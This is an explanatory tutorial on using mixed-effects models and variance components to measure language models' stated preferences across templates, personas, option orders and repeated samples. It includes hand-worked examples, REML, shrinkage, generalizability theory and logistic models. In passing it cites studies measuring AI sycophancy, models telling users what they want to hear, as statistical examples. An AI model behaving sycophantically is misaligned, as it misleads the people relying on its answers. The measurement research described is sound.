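# Variance components and mixed-effects models for language model preference data

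## What is being measured when a language model states a preference?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then picking one. When a researcher asks a model which of two tasks it would rather do, or how much it likes a name on a scale of 1 to 10, it usually answers. Researchers collect thousands of these answers and look for regularities, some of which are strong. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, showed pairs of numbers to five models and asked which number each model preferred. Every model picked the larger one in 70% to 79% of comparisons. "Preference" here means only a tendency to rate or choose some things above others, whether or not the model feels anything about them.

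A language model's answer may also change for reasons that have little to do with the options offered. The researcher might reword the question, swap the order of the options, ask in French or ask the same question again. A mixed-effects model is a regression model that splits the variation in such answers among its sources and estimates how much each source adds, an amount called a variance component. Animal breeders, educational testers and psychologists used mixed-effects models because their measurements also came in groups that shared a parent, a school or a test question. They did so for decades before anyone used them on language models.

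### Three ways of asking

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a model likes two tasks, writing a sonnet and reconciling a ledger.

The most direct method is a rating. The researcher asks how much the model would like to do each task, from 1 to 10, and gets a 7 for the sonnet and a 4 for the ledger. Ratings show how strong a preference is, but they also depend on how the model uses the scale. A model that gives 8 or 9 to nearly everything has a response bias, a tendency to answer a certain way regardless of the task.

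A forced choice puts both tasks into one prompt and allows only two answers. The prompt in *Incoherent Values* (2026) is a typical one: it presents two states of the world as Option A and Option B, asks which the model would prefer, and ends with 'Please respond with only "A" or "B".' The model can no longer call both tasks an 8. On the other hand, this format yields a choice even where the model has no settled preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed two further answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. The neutral answers turned out to matter. When the researchers ranked the values by forced choices, the ranking for one Llama model correlated at only about 0.2 with its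 choices in concrete dilemmas. When they allowed neutral answers and ranked by the decisive ones alone, the correlation rose to about 0.7. So many an "A" in forced-choice data may record little more than what a model does when it has to pick something. (A "Depends" could equally be a trained habit of caution, so the wider format has no automatic claim to be the true one.)

The remaining method uses questionnaires from psychology, which measure personality and values by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable". *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, reports that researchers commonly keep the original statements and reformat them as prompts. For the sonnet, a statement might be "I enjoy tasks that let me play with words". Averaging the answers to many statements helps,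 but the questionnaire may be in the model's training data, and the model may tend to agree with statements whatever they say. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes models that endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert".

Results can also differ between formats. Ye and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's forced choices about values or politics did not match its free-text answers.

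Whatever the format, the data end up as a table with one row per answer. Lin defines the row as one response to one item in one session. An item is one thing the model has to rate or choose, here a task. With ratings, a few rows might look like this:

| Model | Item | Template | Persona | Language | Sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | sonnet | 1 | none | English | 1 | 7 |
| First | sonnet | 1 | none | English | 2 | 8 |
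| First | sonnet | 2 | none | English | 1 | 5 |
| First | ledger | 1 | none | English | 1 | 4 |
| Second | sonnet | 1 | none | English | 1 | 4 |

The top two rows belong to the same cell because they share every entry except the sample number. For forced choices, the item column holds a pair of tasks, an extra column records which task came first, and the answer is the task the model chose. The table for the main design in Blumer and colleagues has 20,000 rows, one for each combination of 200 pairs, two orders and 50 wordings of the question.

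### Why the answer changes

The researcher usually cares most about the item. The first model gives the sonnet a 7 and the ledger a 4, and people normally call that gap a preference.

The score for the same sonnet can also change with the template, which is one wording and format of the question into which any item fits. The sonnet gets a 7 when the question is "How much would you like to do this task, from 1 to 10?" and a 5 when it is "Rate the appeal of the following task (1 = none, 10 = very strong)." Both wordings are acceptable, and many others are possible. Blumer and colleagues had a language model paraphrase one plain question, ten versions at a time, until they had 50. Their set includes "Which of these two names would you champion?" and "Which of the two names do you personally fancy?"

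A persona is a character or role that the prompt assigns to the model before the question. With "You are a retired accountant" at the top, the ledger's score rises to 6 and the sonnet's falls to 5. Whether this change counts as noise depends on the study. Ye and colleagues describe some researchers who use personas to simulate many respondents with one model, and others who use them to test whether a model's values are stable.

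The effect of language is hard to separate from the effect of wording, because translating a question changes both. The sonnet's rating rises by one point, to 8, when the question is asked in French, but with only one prompt in each language, we can't tell whether the increase comes from French or from that particular French sentence.

In a forced choice, the order of the options also matters, because some models tend to choose whichever comes first. When Blumer and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 51%. A study that always listed the sonnet first would count some of this order effect as a preference for the sonnet.

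Answers also vary by chance. The researcher sends exactly the same prompt five times and gets 7, 8, 7, 6 and 7. Each answer is a sample, and samples from the same prompt are called repeated samples.

The last source of variation is the model itself. A second model gives the sonnet a 4 and the ledger an 8. Even "the same" model can change during a study because, as Lin warns, providers update models without notice.

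Each of these sources needs its own kind of repetition. Extra samples, for example, cannot replace extra prompts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft about using models to label texts, sets separate budgets for the number of prompts, samples per prompt and models.

### What temperature zero does

Many studies try to remove randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how the program picks a token from the probabilities the model computes. At temperature 1, the program picks each token in proportion to its probability, while at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

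Suppose the model gives the sonnet a probability of 0.51 and the ledger 0.49. At temperature 1, it chooses the sonnet in about half of a hundred repeated samples. At temperature 0, it chooses the sonnet in all hundred, although the probabilities have not changed. A model that gave the sonnet a probability of 0.99 would also choose it every time at temperature 0.

Greedy decoding distorts comparisons as well as single results. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, imagine a model that simulates a shopper after one of two brands cuts its price. The greedy answer flips if the probability of buying that brand rises from 0.49 to 0.51, but not if it rises from 0.01 to 0.49. Likewise, two templates compared at temperature zero can look drastically different or identical depending on whether their probabilities fall on the same side of one half.

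Where the software exposes the model's probabilities, a researcher can record them directly. Sun and Zhang prove that, with sampling at temperature 1, the probabilities at the token that settles the choice average out to the long-run share of choices. In their simulated-shopper study, recording probabilities took about a twentieth of the computation. If a model writes out reasoning first, the probability at the deciding token depends on that reasoning, so the researcher still has to average over several runs.

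Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) states that greedy decoding is repeatable only when the weights, prompt, decoding settings and numerical environment are all fixed. Commercial services rarely offer a fixed numerical environment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to server load. The number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the rounding, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied.

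The most probable answer is also not always the best one to record. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models stood in for human survey respondents, and lowering the temperature made their predictions worse with every prompting method. That result is about predicting people and not directly about a model's own preferences, but minority answers are lost in both cases. Lin notes that a run at temperature zero, however steady its answers, does not test the effects of wording or model version.

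### The statistical terms

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. The five answers 7, 8, 7, 6 and 7 have a mean of 7, and their squared distances from it add up to 2. For a sample, the convention is to divide this sum by one less than the number of answers, which gives a variance of 0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.7 here.

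The standard error measures how far an estimate, such as a mean, would typically land from its long-run value if the researcher repeated the sampling. For these five answers it is √(0.5/5), or about 0.32. Collecting more samples shrinks the standard error but not the variance, because the model's answers are as scattered as before.

A crossed design combines every level of one factor with every level of the others, so both tasks appear in both templates for both models. In a nested design, each level of one factor occurs within only one level of another. Samples are nested in prompts because the third answer to template 1 has no special connection to the third answer to template 2. Nesting can also be accidental. If the sonnet appears only in template 1 and the ledger only in template 2, we cannot separate a preference for sonnets from the effect of the template.

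An interaction is the part of a result that depends on a combination of factors. Switching from template 1 to template 2 lowers the first model's sonnet rating from 7 to 5 and raises the second model's from 4 to 5, which is a model-by-template interaction. The first model rates the sonnet above the ledger, and the second does the reverse. This is a model-by-item interaction, and it is much closer to what people mean when they say two models have different preferences. A model that rates every task one point higher than another model does may only have a different response bias.

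A researcher estimates a fixed effect for specific levels and makes no claim about any others. The gap between the two models is a fixed effect if the study is about those two models. For a random effect, the researcher treats the levels as draws from a larger population and describes that population by its variance. Template is a random effect if the two templates stand in for all the reasonable ways of asking about a task.

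Psychologists call treating a sample of test materials as if it were everything there is the fixed-effect fallacy. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds a similar error in studies that take one answer from each prompt and compare the prompts. Template 1 alone gave answers from 6 to 8. If another template had the same average and spread, single answers from the two could still differ by two points, and the researcher would attribute the difference to the wording.

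### Five hundred answers to one template

The opposite mistake is to ask one prompt many times. Suppose the researcher puts the sonnet into template 1, collects 500 answers and finds a mean of 7.0 with a standard error of 0.03. That figure is correct only for the model's average answer to this exact prompt. The paper will probably say that the model rates writing sonnets at 7, without mentioning template 1.

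The reported standard error greatly understates the uncertainty in that broader claim. Suppose the averages for all reasonable templates scatter around the model's overall average with a standard deviation of 1.2. Template 1 is a single draw from that scatter, so its average will typically miss the overall average by about 1.2 points, nearly forty times the reported standard error. Collecting ten thousand more answers to template 1 would not reduce this error.

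Survey statisticians measure the precision lost to clustering with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, takes from Leslie Kish. It equals 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. In the sonnet example, the variance between templates is 1.44 (1.2 squared) and the variance within a template is 0.5, so ρ is 0.74 and the design effect is about 371. The 500 answers therefore give about as much information as 1.3 answers (500/371), each to a different template.

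Counting dependent observations as if they were independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a computer network, where a million data packets from one test run are a million observations of one experimental unit. With language models, the dependence comes from the prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that answers to one prompt share its difficulty, its topic and any influence it has on the model, so counting them separately always overstates how much information they provide.

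Even if each of the 500 answers came from a fresh session, together they are closer to one respondent answering the same question 500 times than to 500 respondents. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated answers to one prompt may be independent draws from that model's output distribution, but they are still unlike answers from different people, and treating them as separate participants inflates the sample size.

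Treating responses to the same prompt as independent matters more when a study has few prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models to 350 prompts. These data are not preferences, but they have the same structure. The paper first treated the responses as independent, then reported that they carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, so its original confidence intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. Every main effect kept its direction when the paper analyzed the data by prompt. In a study with only one prompt, the same error can invalidate the whole conclusion.

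A simple defense is to average first and test afterward. In their significance tests, Blumer and colleagues count each pair of items once, although they compared it up to 100 times. As Lin observes, averaging discards information about how much the answers varied. A mixed-effects model keeps every row, so a researcher can study two questions that a single average leaves open. The first is how much of the variation in the answers comes from the tasks, and how much from the templates, personas, language, order or chance. The second is how far a result generalizes, such as whether the 7 for sonnets is specific to one prompt or would hold for wordings that nobody has tried.

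## How does a mixed-effects model divide the variance?

Take a crossed design in which one language model rates several items in several templates, with more than one sample per cell. A mixed-effects model treats each rating as a sum of five parts:

rating = mean + item + template + item-by-template + sampling noise

In symbols, this is yᵢₜₛ = μ + aᵢ + bₜ + cᵢₜ + eᵢₜₛ, where i is the item, t is the template and s is the sample.

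### The five parts

The mean, μ, is the language model's average rating over every item and template the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, including untested ones. An item's effect is its average rating across all those templates minus μ. If μ is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the language model's average rating for sonnet-writing across all those templates is 70, the item effect for sonnet-writing is +20.

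The template effect is the shift that one wording causes equally for all items. A question that begins "How delighted would you be to" might raise the average rating by 6 points. The item-by-template effect is what remains in a cell's long-run average after subtracting the mean, the item effect and the template effect. For example, the "delighted" wording might raise ratings of sonnets by 8 points and ratings of ledgers by only 4. Sampling noise is the difference between one answer and the long-run average of its cell.

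The mean is a fixed effect and the other four parts are random effects. A regression with both kinds is called "mixed", as Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014) explain in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, which describes a widely used package for the statistical language R. A study could add other fixed effects, such as the gap between English and French prompts. Forced choices need a modified version of the sum.

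The variance of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance, which measures whether they tend to rise and fall together. If all the covariances are zero, the variances simply add:

variance of one rating = item variance + template variance + item-by-template variance + noise variance

*Symbolic Formulae for Linear Mixed Models* (2019) states the usual assumption that the random effects and the noise are independent of each other and normally distributed. The variances add under a weaker condition, which is that the effects and the noise are uncorrelated. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, points out that random sampling, together with the definition of each effect as a deviation from an average, already makes the effects uncorrelated. Effects can be uncorrelated without being independent. For example, on a scale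 that stops at 100, a task with an average of 97 leaves much less room for noise than a task with an average of 50, so the size of the noise depends on the task. The noise still averages zero for both tasks, so it is uncorrelated with the task effect and the variances still add. The noise variance is then an average over tasks.

If a researcher writes enthusiastic templates for pleasant tasks and dry ones for dull tasks, item and template effects will be positively correlated, and the four variances will add up to less than the total variance. Crossing every item with every template prevents this.

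### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose the language model rates each of three tasks twice in each of three templates. Each cell of the table shows the average of the two ratings.

| Task | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile a ledger | 26 | 28 | 36 | 30 |
| Translate a menu | 42 | 50 | 58 | 50 |
| Write a sonnet | 64 | 72 | 74 | 70 |
| Average | 44 | 50 | 56 | 50 |

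The two samples in each cell are one point below and one point above the cell's average, so the ledger's samples in template 1 scored 25 and 27. The 25 splits into 50 (mean) − 20 (ledger) − 6 (template 1) + 2 (this ledger-template pair) − 1 (noise). These terms are estimates of the true effects, because the table's averages cover only three tasks and three templates.

The next step is to compute a mean square for each part. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that can vary freely. The deviations of three values from their average must add up to zero, so any two determine the third, and there are two degrees of freedom.

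- **Item.** The task averages lie −20, 0 and 20 from 50. Their squares add up to 800. Each task has six answers, so the sum of squares is 6 × 800 = 4,800. Dividing by 2 gives 2,400.
- **Template.** The template averages lie −6, 0 and 6 from 50. Their squares add up to 72, and each template also has six answers. That gives 432, and dividing by 2 gives 216.
- **Item-by-template.** Removing the mean, the item effect and the template effect from each cell leaves 2, −2, 0 for the ledger, −2, 0, 2 for the menu and 0, 2, −2 for the sonnet. The squares add up to 24, and two answers per cell make 48. The degrees of freedom are (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, which gives 12.
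- **Noise.** Each of the 18 answers is one point from its cell average, so the sum of squares is 18. Each of the nine cells has one degree of freedom, which gives 2.

The four sums of squares add up to 4,800 + 432 + 48 + 18 = 5,298. The squared distances of all 18 answers from 50 also add up to 5,298, so the four sums account for all the variation in the answers.

### From mean squares to variance components

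The mean square for items reflects interaction and noise as well as item variance. The three task averages, 30, 50 and 70, have a variance of 800/2 = 400. Because each average covers only three templates and six answers, 400 estimates the item variance plus a third of the interaction variance and a sixth of the noise variance. Template effects don't contribute, because all three tasks used the same three templates. The mean square is six times as large, so it estimates (6 × item variance) + (2 × interaction variance) + noise variance.

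The long-run average of a mean square is its expected mean square. Equating each observed mean square with its expected value gives four equations in four unknowns, which the researcher solves from the bottom row upward:

| Source | Mean square | Expected mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 2,400 | noise + 2 × interaction + 6 × item | (2,400 − 12)/6 = 398 |
| Template | 216 | noise + 2 × interaction + 6 × template | (216 − 12)/6 = 34 |
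| Item-by-template | 12 | noise + 2 × interaction | (12 − 2)/2 = 5 |
| Noise | 2 | noise | 2 |

The 2 is the number of samples per cell. The 6 in the item row is three templates times two samples, and the 6 in the template row is three tasks times two samples. We can check the components by recomputing the variances they came from. For the task averages, 398 + 5/3 + 2/6 = 400. The template averages 44, 50 and 56 have a variance of 36, and 34 + 5/3 + 2/6 = 36.

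The total variance is 439. Tasks account for 90.7% of it, templates for 7.7%, the interaction for 1.1% and noise for 0.5%. The total estimates the variance of single answers when each comes from a new task in a new template. The ordinary variance of the 18 answers in the table is smaller, about 312 (5,298/17), because answers about the same task resemble each other.

A variance estimated from three tasks is very imprecise. If the item effects are normal, a 95% interval for the item component runs from about 106 to about 15,800, even though ratings between 0 and 100 cannot have a variance above 2,500. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) therefore recommends a fully crossed design with many levels of every factor.

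A third crossed factor, such as a persona, adds terms to the subtraction. In an exercise in Brennan's module, 100 people answer 5 essay questions and 6 raters score every essay. The mean squares are 6.20 for people, 1.60 for person-by-question, 0.26 for person-by-rater and 0.16 for the residual. The person component is (6.20 − 1.60 − 0.26 + 0.16)/(5 × 6) = 0.15. The formula adds the residual back once because both subtracted mean squares contain it, so subtracting them removes it twice.

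### One sample per cell

The noise estimate in the worked example came entirely from differences between two answers to the same prompt. With one answer per cell, there are no such differences, so noise has no degrees of freedom. The item-by-template mean square then estimates the sum of the interaction and noise components, which would be 5 + 2 = 7 in the example. The researcher can still estimate the item and template components, because their formulas subtract the sum as a whole.

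This matters because a large interaction means that the language model's ranking of the tasks depends on the wording, whereas large noise may hide a ranking that every wording shares. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates the two by including one term for error that belongs to a cell and another for variation among repeated calls within it. The paper studies judgments and benchmark scores, not preferences.

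Repeated samples do not solve every version of this problem. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) studied AI systems that decide what a complaining bank customer should receive. The systems make decisions rather than express preferences, but the design is crossed. Two language models each rewrote every complaint in the style of 36 personas, and a third system scored each rewrite once under each of six option orders. The four-way interaction therefore cannot be separated from noise, but together they make up only 3.8% of the variance within complaints. The ambiguity is more serious for the combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model, which makes up 38.9%. Each model rewrote a complaint only once per persona, so this share could come from the wording of a particular rewrite or from a persona effect that differs between the rewriting models. Scoring the same texts again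 would not separate these explanations, so Priest would need several rewrites per persona from each model. A rating from a single French prompt has the same ambiguity.

### Why an estimated variance can be negative

Estimating a variance component by subtraction can give a negative number, although a true variance cannot be negative. If the template mean square in the worked example had been 6 instead of 216, the estimated template component would have been (6 − 12)/6 = −1.

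Variance estimates often come out negative when the true component is small. If templates made no difference, the template and interaction mean squares would have the same expected value, and either could be larger by chance. In a three-by-three design with normal effects, the template estimate would then be negative about 56% of the time. Priest found one negative component, about −0.00000001, and set it to zero, which changed none of the reported shares. This practice is common, but it makes the average estimate over many studies slightly too high. A zero in a published table may therefore mean only that the study was too small to detect the component.

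Negative estimates can also result from a mistake in the regression model. Suppose each template asks the language model to rank the three tasks from 1 to 3. Every template then has an average rank of exactly 2, so the mean square for templates is zero. The estimated template component therefore cannot be positive, and it is negative if there is any interaction or noise. Ranks violate the assumption of uncorrelated effects because a rank given to one task is no longer available to the others. More data would not fix this, so the researcher needs a model for ranks.

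### Unbalanced data and restricted maximum likelihood

The arithmetic was easy because every cell had the same number of answers. Real tables have gaps, because a language model refuses to rate a task or writes text with no number in it. Suppose both answers for the ledger in template 3 are missing. The ledger's average falls from 30 to 27 because it has lost its most favorable wording, and template 3's average rises from 56 to 66 because it has lost its lowest-rated task. The template effects no longer cancel when the researcher compares tasks, so the simple subtractions give wrong results.

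Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, handles such tables. Any proposed set of components implies a covariance for each pair of answers. Two answers from the same cell share an item, a template and an interaction, so their covariance is the sum of those three components. Answers about the same task in different templates share only the item component, and answers with neither in common have a covariance of zero. Assuming normal distributions, a program calculates how probable the observed answers would be under one set of components, then adjusts the set until that probability is as high as possible. In the table with gaps, the other two tasks provide evidence that template 3 produces high ratings, and the calculation accounts for this when estimating the ledger's position.

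Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for having to estimate the fixed effects. Ordinary maximum likelihood treats the estimated mean as if it were the true one. As a group, answers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so its variance estimate tends to be too small. For the five sonnet ratings 7, 8, 7, 6 and 7, ordinary maximum likelihood gives 2/5 = 0.4. REML is restricted to contrasts among the answers, which do not depend on the mean, and gives 2/4 = 0.5, the usual sample variance.

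For balanced data, REML and the expected mean squares give identical components as long as none of the estimates is negative, so the worked example would again yield 398, 34, 5 and 2. In lme4, the researcher requests this analysis with one line:

`rating ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | template) + (1 | item:template)`

The first 1 is the overall mean, each bracket adds a random shift for every level of the factor named in it, and the program adds the noise term automatically. The program restricts variance estimates to zero or more, so it reports zero where the subtraction would give a negative number. Messing also uses REML through lme4.

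REML does not correct for missing answers when the language model refuses the tasks it would have rated lowest. Estimates from the remaining answers then overstate how much the language model likes those tasks, which is a reason to count refusals separately.

### Intraclass correlation and shrinkage

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from whatever two answers have in common, and it equals the correlation between those answers. In the worked example, two answers about the same task in different templates have an intraclass correlation of 398/439, or 0.91. Two answers from the same cell have 437/439, or more than 0.99, and two answers that share only a template have 34/439, or 0.08. An intraclass correlation is therefore ambiguous unless the report names what the answers share. The ρ in the design effect, which we used to find that 500 answers to one sonnet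 template were equivalent to 1.3 independent answers, is also an intraclass correlation. Those answers shared a template and the task was fixed, so the calculation did not include item variance.

The components also improve the estimates for individual tasks. The highest task average is probably high partly because of luck with templates and samples, so a good prediction pulls it back toward the overall mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage and call the resulting values best linear unbiased predictions (BLUPs). Charles Roy Henderson, an American statistician who worked on livestock breeding, derived them in 1950. By convention, researchers "estimate" fixed effects and "predict" random ones.

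In a balanced design, the predicted item effect is the observed deviation multiplied by

item variance / (item variance + interaction variance/templates + noise variance/answers)

where the last division uses all the answers about one task. For the sonnet this factor is 398/400 = 0.995, so the observed +20 becomes +19.9. The shrinkage is tiny because the three tasks differ far more than the wording or the sampling can explain. In noisier data it is substantial, and with gaps in the table, tasks with fewer answers shrink more.

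In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) compute BLUPs for interactions instead of items. Ten language models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as concreteness and arousal, with five samples per cell. The data are word ratings, not preferences. The regression has the same form as the one above, with "language model" in place of "template", so the interaction describes how one language model departs from the others on a particular word. The predicted interactions form a profile of these departures for each language model, excluding its general tendency to rate high or low.

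### The method's origin in educational testing

Classical test theory, the older approach to measuring ability, divides a test score into a true score and a single error term. But a student's essay mark depends on both the essay question and the person marking it, and a school that wants more reliable marks needs to know which of the two adds more error. Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance, which supplies the mean squares, offered a way to separate them. Brennan's 2003 paper lists Fisher, Cyril Burt, Cyril Hoyt, Robert Ebel and E. F. Lindquist among those whose work between 1920 and 1955 influenced later research.

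Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam turned these ideas into generalizability theory. They wrote technical reports in 1960 and 1961 and revised them into three journal articles, each with a different first author. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) extended the theory to measurements that vary in two ways at once, as essay marks do with questions and raters. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and colleagues, 1972) was the book that defined the field. Cronbach was already famous for coefficient alpha, a single number for a test's consistency. He had chosen the first Greek letter because he imagined a family of companion coefficients, but by the time he worked on generalizability theory he had largely lost interest in coefficients.

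The theory shifted attention from significance tests to the sizes of the components. Investigators must also say which questions and raters would be acceptable substitutes for the ones they used. Brennan calls this set the universe of admissible observations, and a student's universe score is their average mark over the whole set. Researchers estimate the components in a generalizability study and can then use them in a decision study to predict the precision of other designs.

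Brennan's module illustrates this with an invented writing test. The variance component is 0.25 for people, 0.06 for questions and 0.02 for raters. The person-by-question component is 0.15 and the person-by-rater component is 0.04, so students' order depends much more on the question than on who marks it. With three questions and two raters, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74. This is the share of the variance in students' averages that reflects their universe scores, leaving out shifts common to everyone, and it has the same form as the shrinkage factor above. If the mark itself matters and not just the order, the difficulty of the chosen questions and the severity of the chosen raters also count as errors, and the corresponding index is 0.68.

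Test designers measure people and treat the questions as a source of error. A researcher who studies one language model's preferences measures tasks instead, so the tasks take the place of the students and the templates take the place of the questions. Brennan notes that the theory allows objects of measurement other than people.

Researchers have since applied the method to essays again, with language models as the raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compares the marks that two people and seven AI systems gave to 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. Human marks were more reliable overall, and combining them with the AI marks raised reliability. Messing also builds on generalizability theory, treating the prompts, judging models and temperature settings of an AI evaluation as the sources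 of error.

### An illustrative study

The worked example has much less noise than a researcher should expect when sampling from a language model. Suppose instead that one language model rates many tasks from 0 to 100 in many templates, with repeated samples at temperature 1. The components below are invented round numbers, chosen for easy calculation.

| Source | Variance component | Share of total | Standard deviation |
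|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 100 | 25% | 10 |
| Template | 16 | 4% | 4 |
| Item-by-template | 60 | 15% | 7.7 |
| Sampling noise | 224 | 56% | 15 |
| Total | 400 | 100% | 20 |

Researchers report shares of variance because variances, unlike standard deviations, add up to the total. More than half of the variance in single answers is chance. The intraclass correlation is 0.25 for two answers about the same task in different templates and 176/400, or 0.44, for two answers from the same cell.

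The template component, at 4%, shifts all tasks equally, so it cancels when the tasks being compared share a template, but the interaction between task and template does not cancel. If the effects are normal and a researcher compares random pairs of tasks on a single template, about 21% of pairs will come out in the opposite order from their averages over all templates, even with unlimited samples. With one sample per task, the order will be wrong for about 33% of pairs.

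Shrinkage is also stronger here. With three templates and two samples in each, the factor is 100/(100 + 60/3 + 224/6), or 0.64, so a task that scores 20 points above average has a predicted item effect of about 13. A researcher who collected one sample per cell would report components of 100, 16 and 284, and could not tell whether the last component, 71% of the total variance, came from wording that changes the ranking or from chance.

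A study as small as the worked example would estimate these components poorly. With three tasks, three templates and two samples per cell, the expected mean squares are 944 for items, 440 for templates, 344 for the interaction and 224 for noise. Although templates do affect the ratings, the estimated template component would be negative in about 48% of such studies.

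## What changes when the data are choices instead of ratings?

The sum of five parts fails when each answer is a yes or a no. Suppose a researcher asks a language model whether it would like to write a sonnet and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the mean is 0.80, the sonnet adds 0.15 and the template adds 0.10, the predicted probability of a yes is 1.05, which is impossible. A single noise variance also can't fit every cell, because an answer with probability p of being yes has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

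### Yes/no answers

A logistic mixed model adds the effects on a different scale. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can take any value. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%, while −1 corresponds to 27%. With the same letters as before, the regression is

logit P(yes) = μ + aᵢ + bₜ + cᵢₜ

The equation has no noise term because the noise enters when the program draws an answer from the probability.

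The same regression can be derived by assuming that every answer has an unobserved score, μ + aᵢ + bₜ + cᵢₜ + e, and that the language model answers yes whenever the score is above zero. If the noise e follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, the probability of a yes is exactly the one in the equation. The variance of this distribution is π²/3, or about 3.29. The data cannot determine the noise variance, because doubling every term in the score, including the noise, would leave every answer unchanged. Statisticians therefore fix it at 3.29 and measure the other variances relative to it. If the template variance is 1 and the only other variation is the noise, templates account for 1/(1 + 3.29), or 23%, of the variance in the hidden score, known as variance on the latent scale.

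Variance components are measured relative to the noise, so less noise makes every component larger. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that for single-token answers, the temperature is exactly the scale of the noise. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log-odds between yes and no, so the template variance rises from 1 to 4 and its share from 23% to 55%, even though the language model computes the same scores. Components from studies that sampled at different temperatures therefore aren't directly comparable.

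The ratio of two components from the same regression avoids this problem because the unit cancels. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studied sycophancy rather than preferences, fitted a log-odds model to five AI systems with a random effect for each of 136 items. The standard deviation between experimental conditions was 2.1 times that between paraphrases of the same condition, so the variance was about 4.4 times as large.

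### Why the share depends on the scale

The 23% is the template's share of the variance on the log-odds scale. Its share of the variance in the yes/no answers themselves depends on the typical template's log-odds, because an equal step in log-odds changes the probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. With the same template variance of 1, if the typical template gives log-odds of 0, the probability of a yes has a variance of 0.043 across templates. A single answer has a variance of 0.25, so templates account for 17% of it. If the typical template gives log-odds of 3, the two variances are 0.0047 and 0.065, and the share drops to 7%.

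All these figures describe the same template effect. The latent share is better for comparing questions whose average answers differ, because it does not shrink when the language model answers yes to nearly every question. The share on the probability scale is better for predicting what users will see. If a report gives "the share of variance due to wording" without naming the scale, readers can't tell whether the figure should be 23% or 7%.

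### Likert answers

A Likert question offers ordered answers, such as 1 for "strongly disagree" up to 5 for "strongly agree". The ordinal version of the logistic model keeps the hidden score but uses several thresholds, called cutpoints, instead of one. With cutpoints at −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, a language model gives a 5 when the score is above 2.5 and a 4 when it is between 1 and 2.5. If the sonnet's score is 1 before noise, the chance of a 5 is 18% and the chance of a 4 is 32%. A template that adds 1 to the score raises the chance of a 5 to 38%. The noise variance is still 3.29, so variance shares are calculated as they are for yes/no answers.

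Cutpoints are useful because language models do not use rating scales evenly. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to measure properties of texts, rather than preferences, on a scale from 1 to 9. When rating how negative campaign advertisements were, Llama-3.3-70B answered 1 or 8 for most of them. An ordinary mixed model treats the gap between 1 and 8 as seven equal steps. The ordinal model can place the cutpoints for the unused numbers close together, so it estimates the gap from the data. If two language models concentrate their answers on different numbers, however, each needs its own cutpoints.

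The usual ordinal model also assumes proportional odds, meaning that an effect moves the score by the same amount at every cutpoint. A template that pushes answers toward both ends of the scale violates this assumption.

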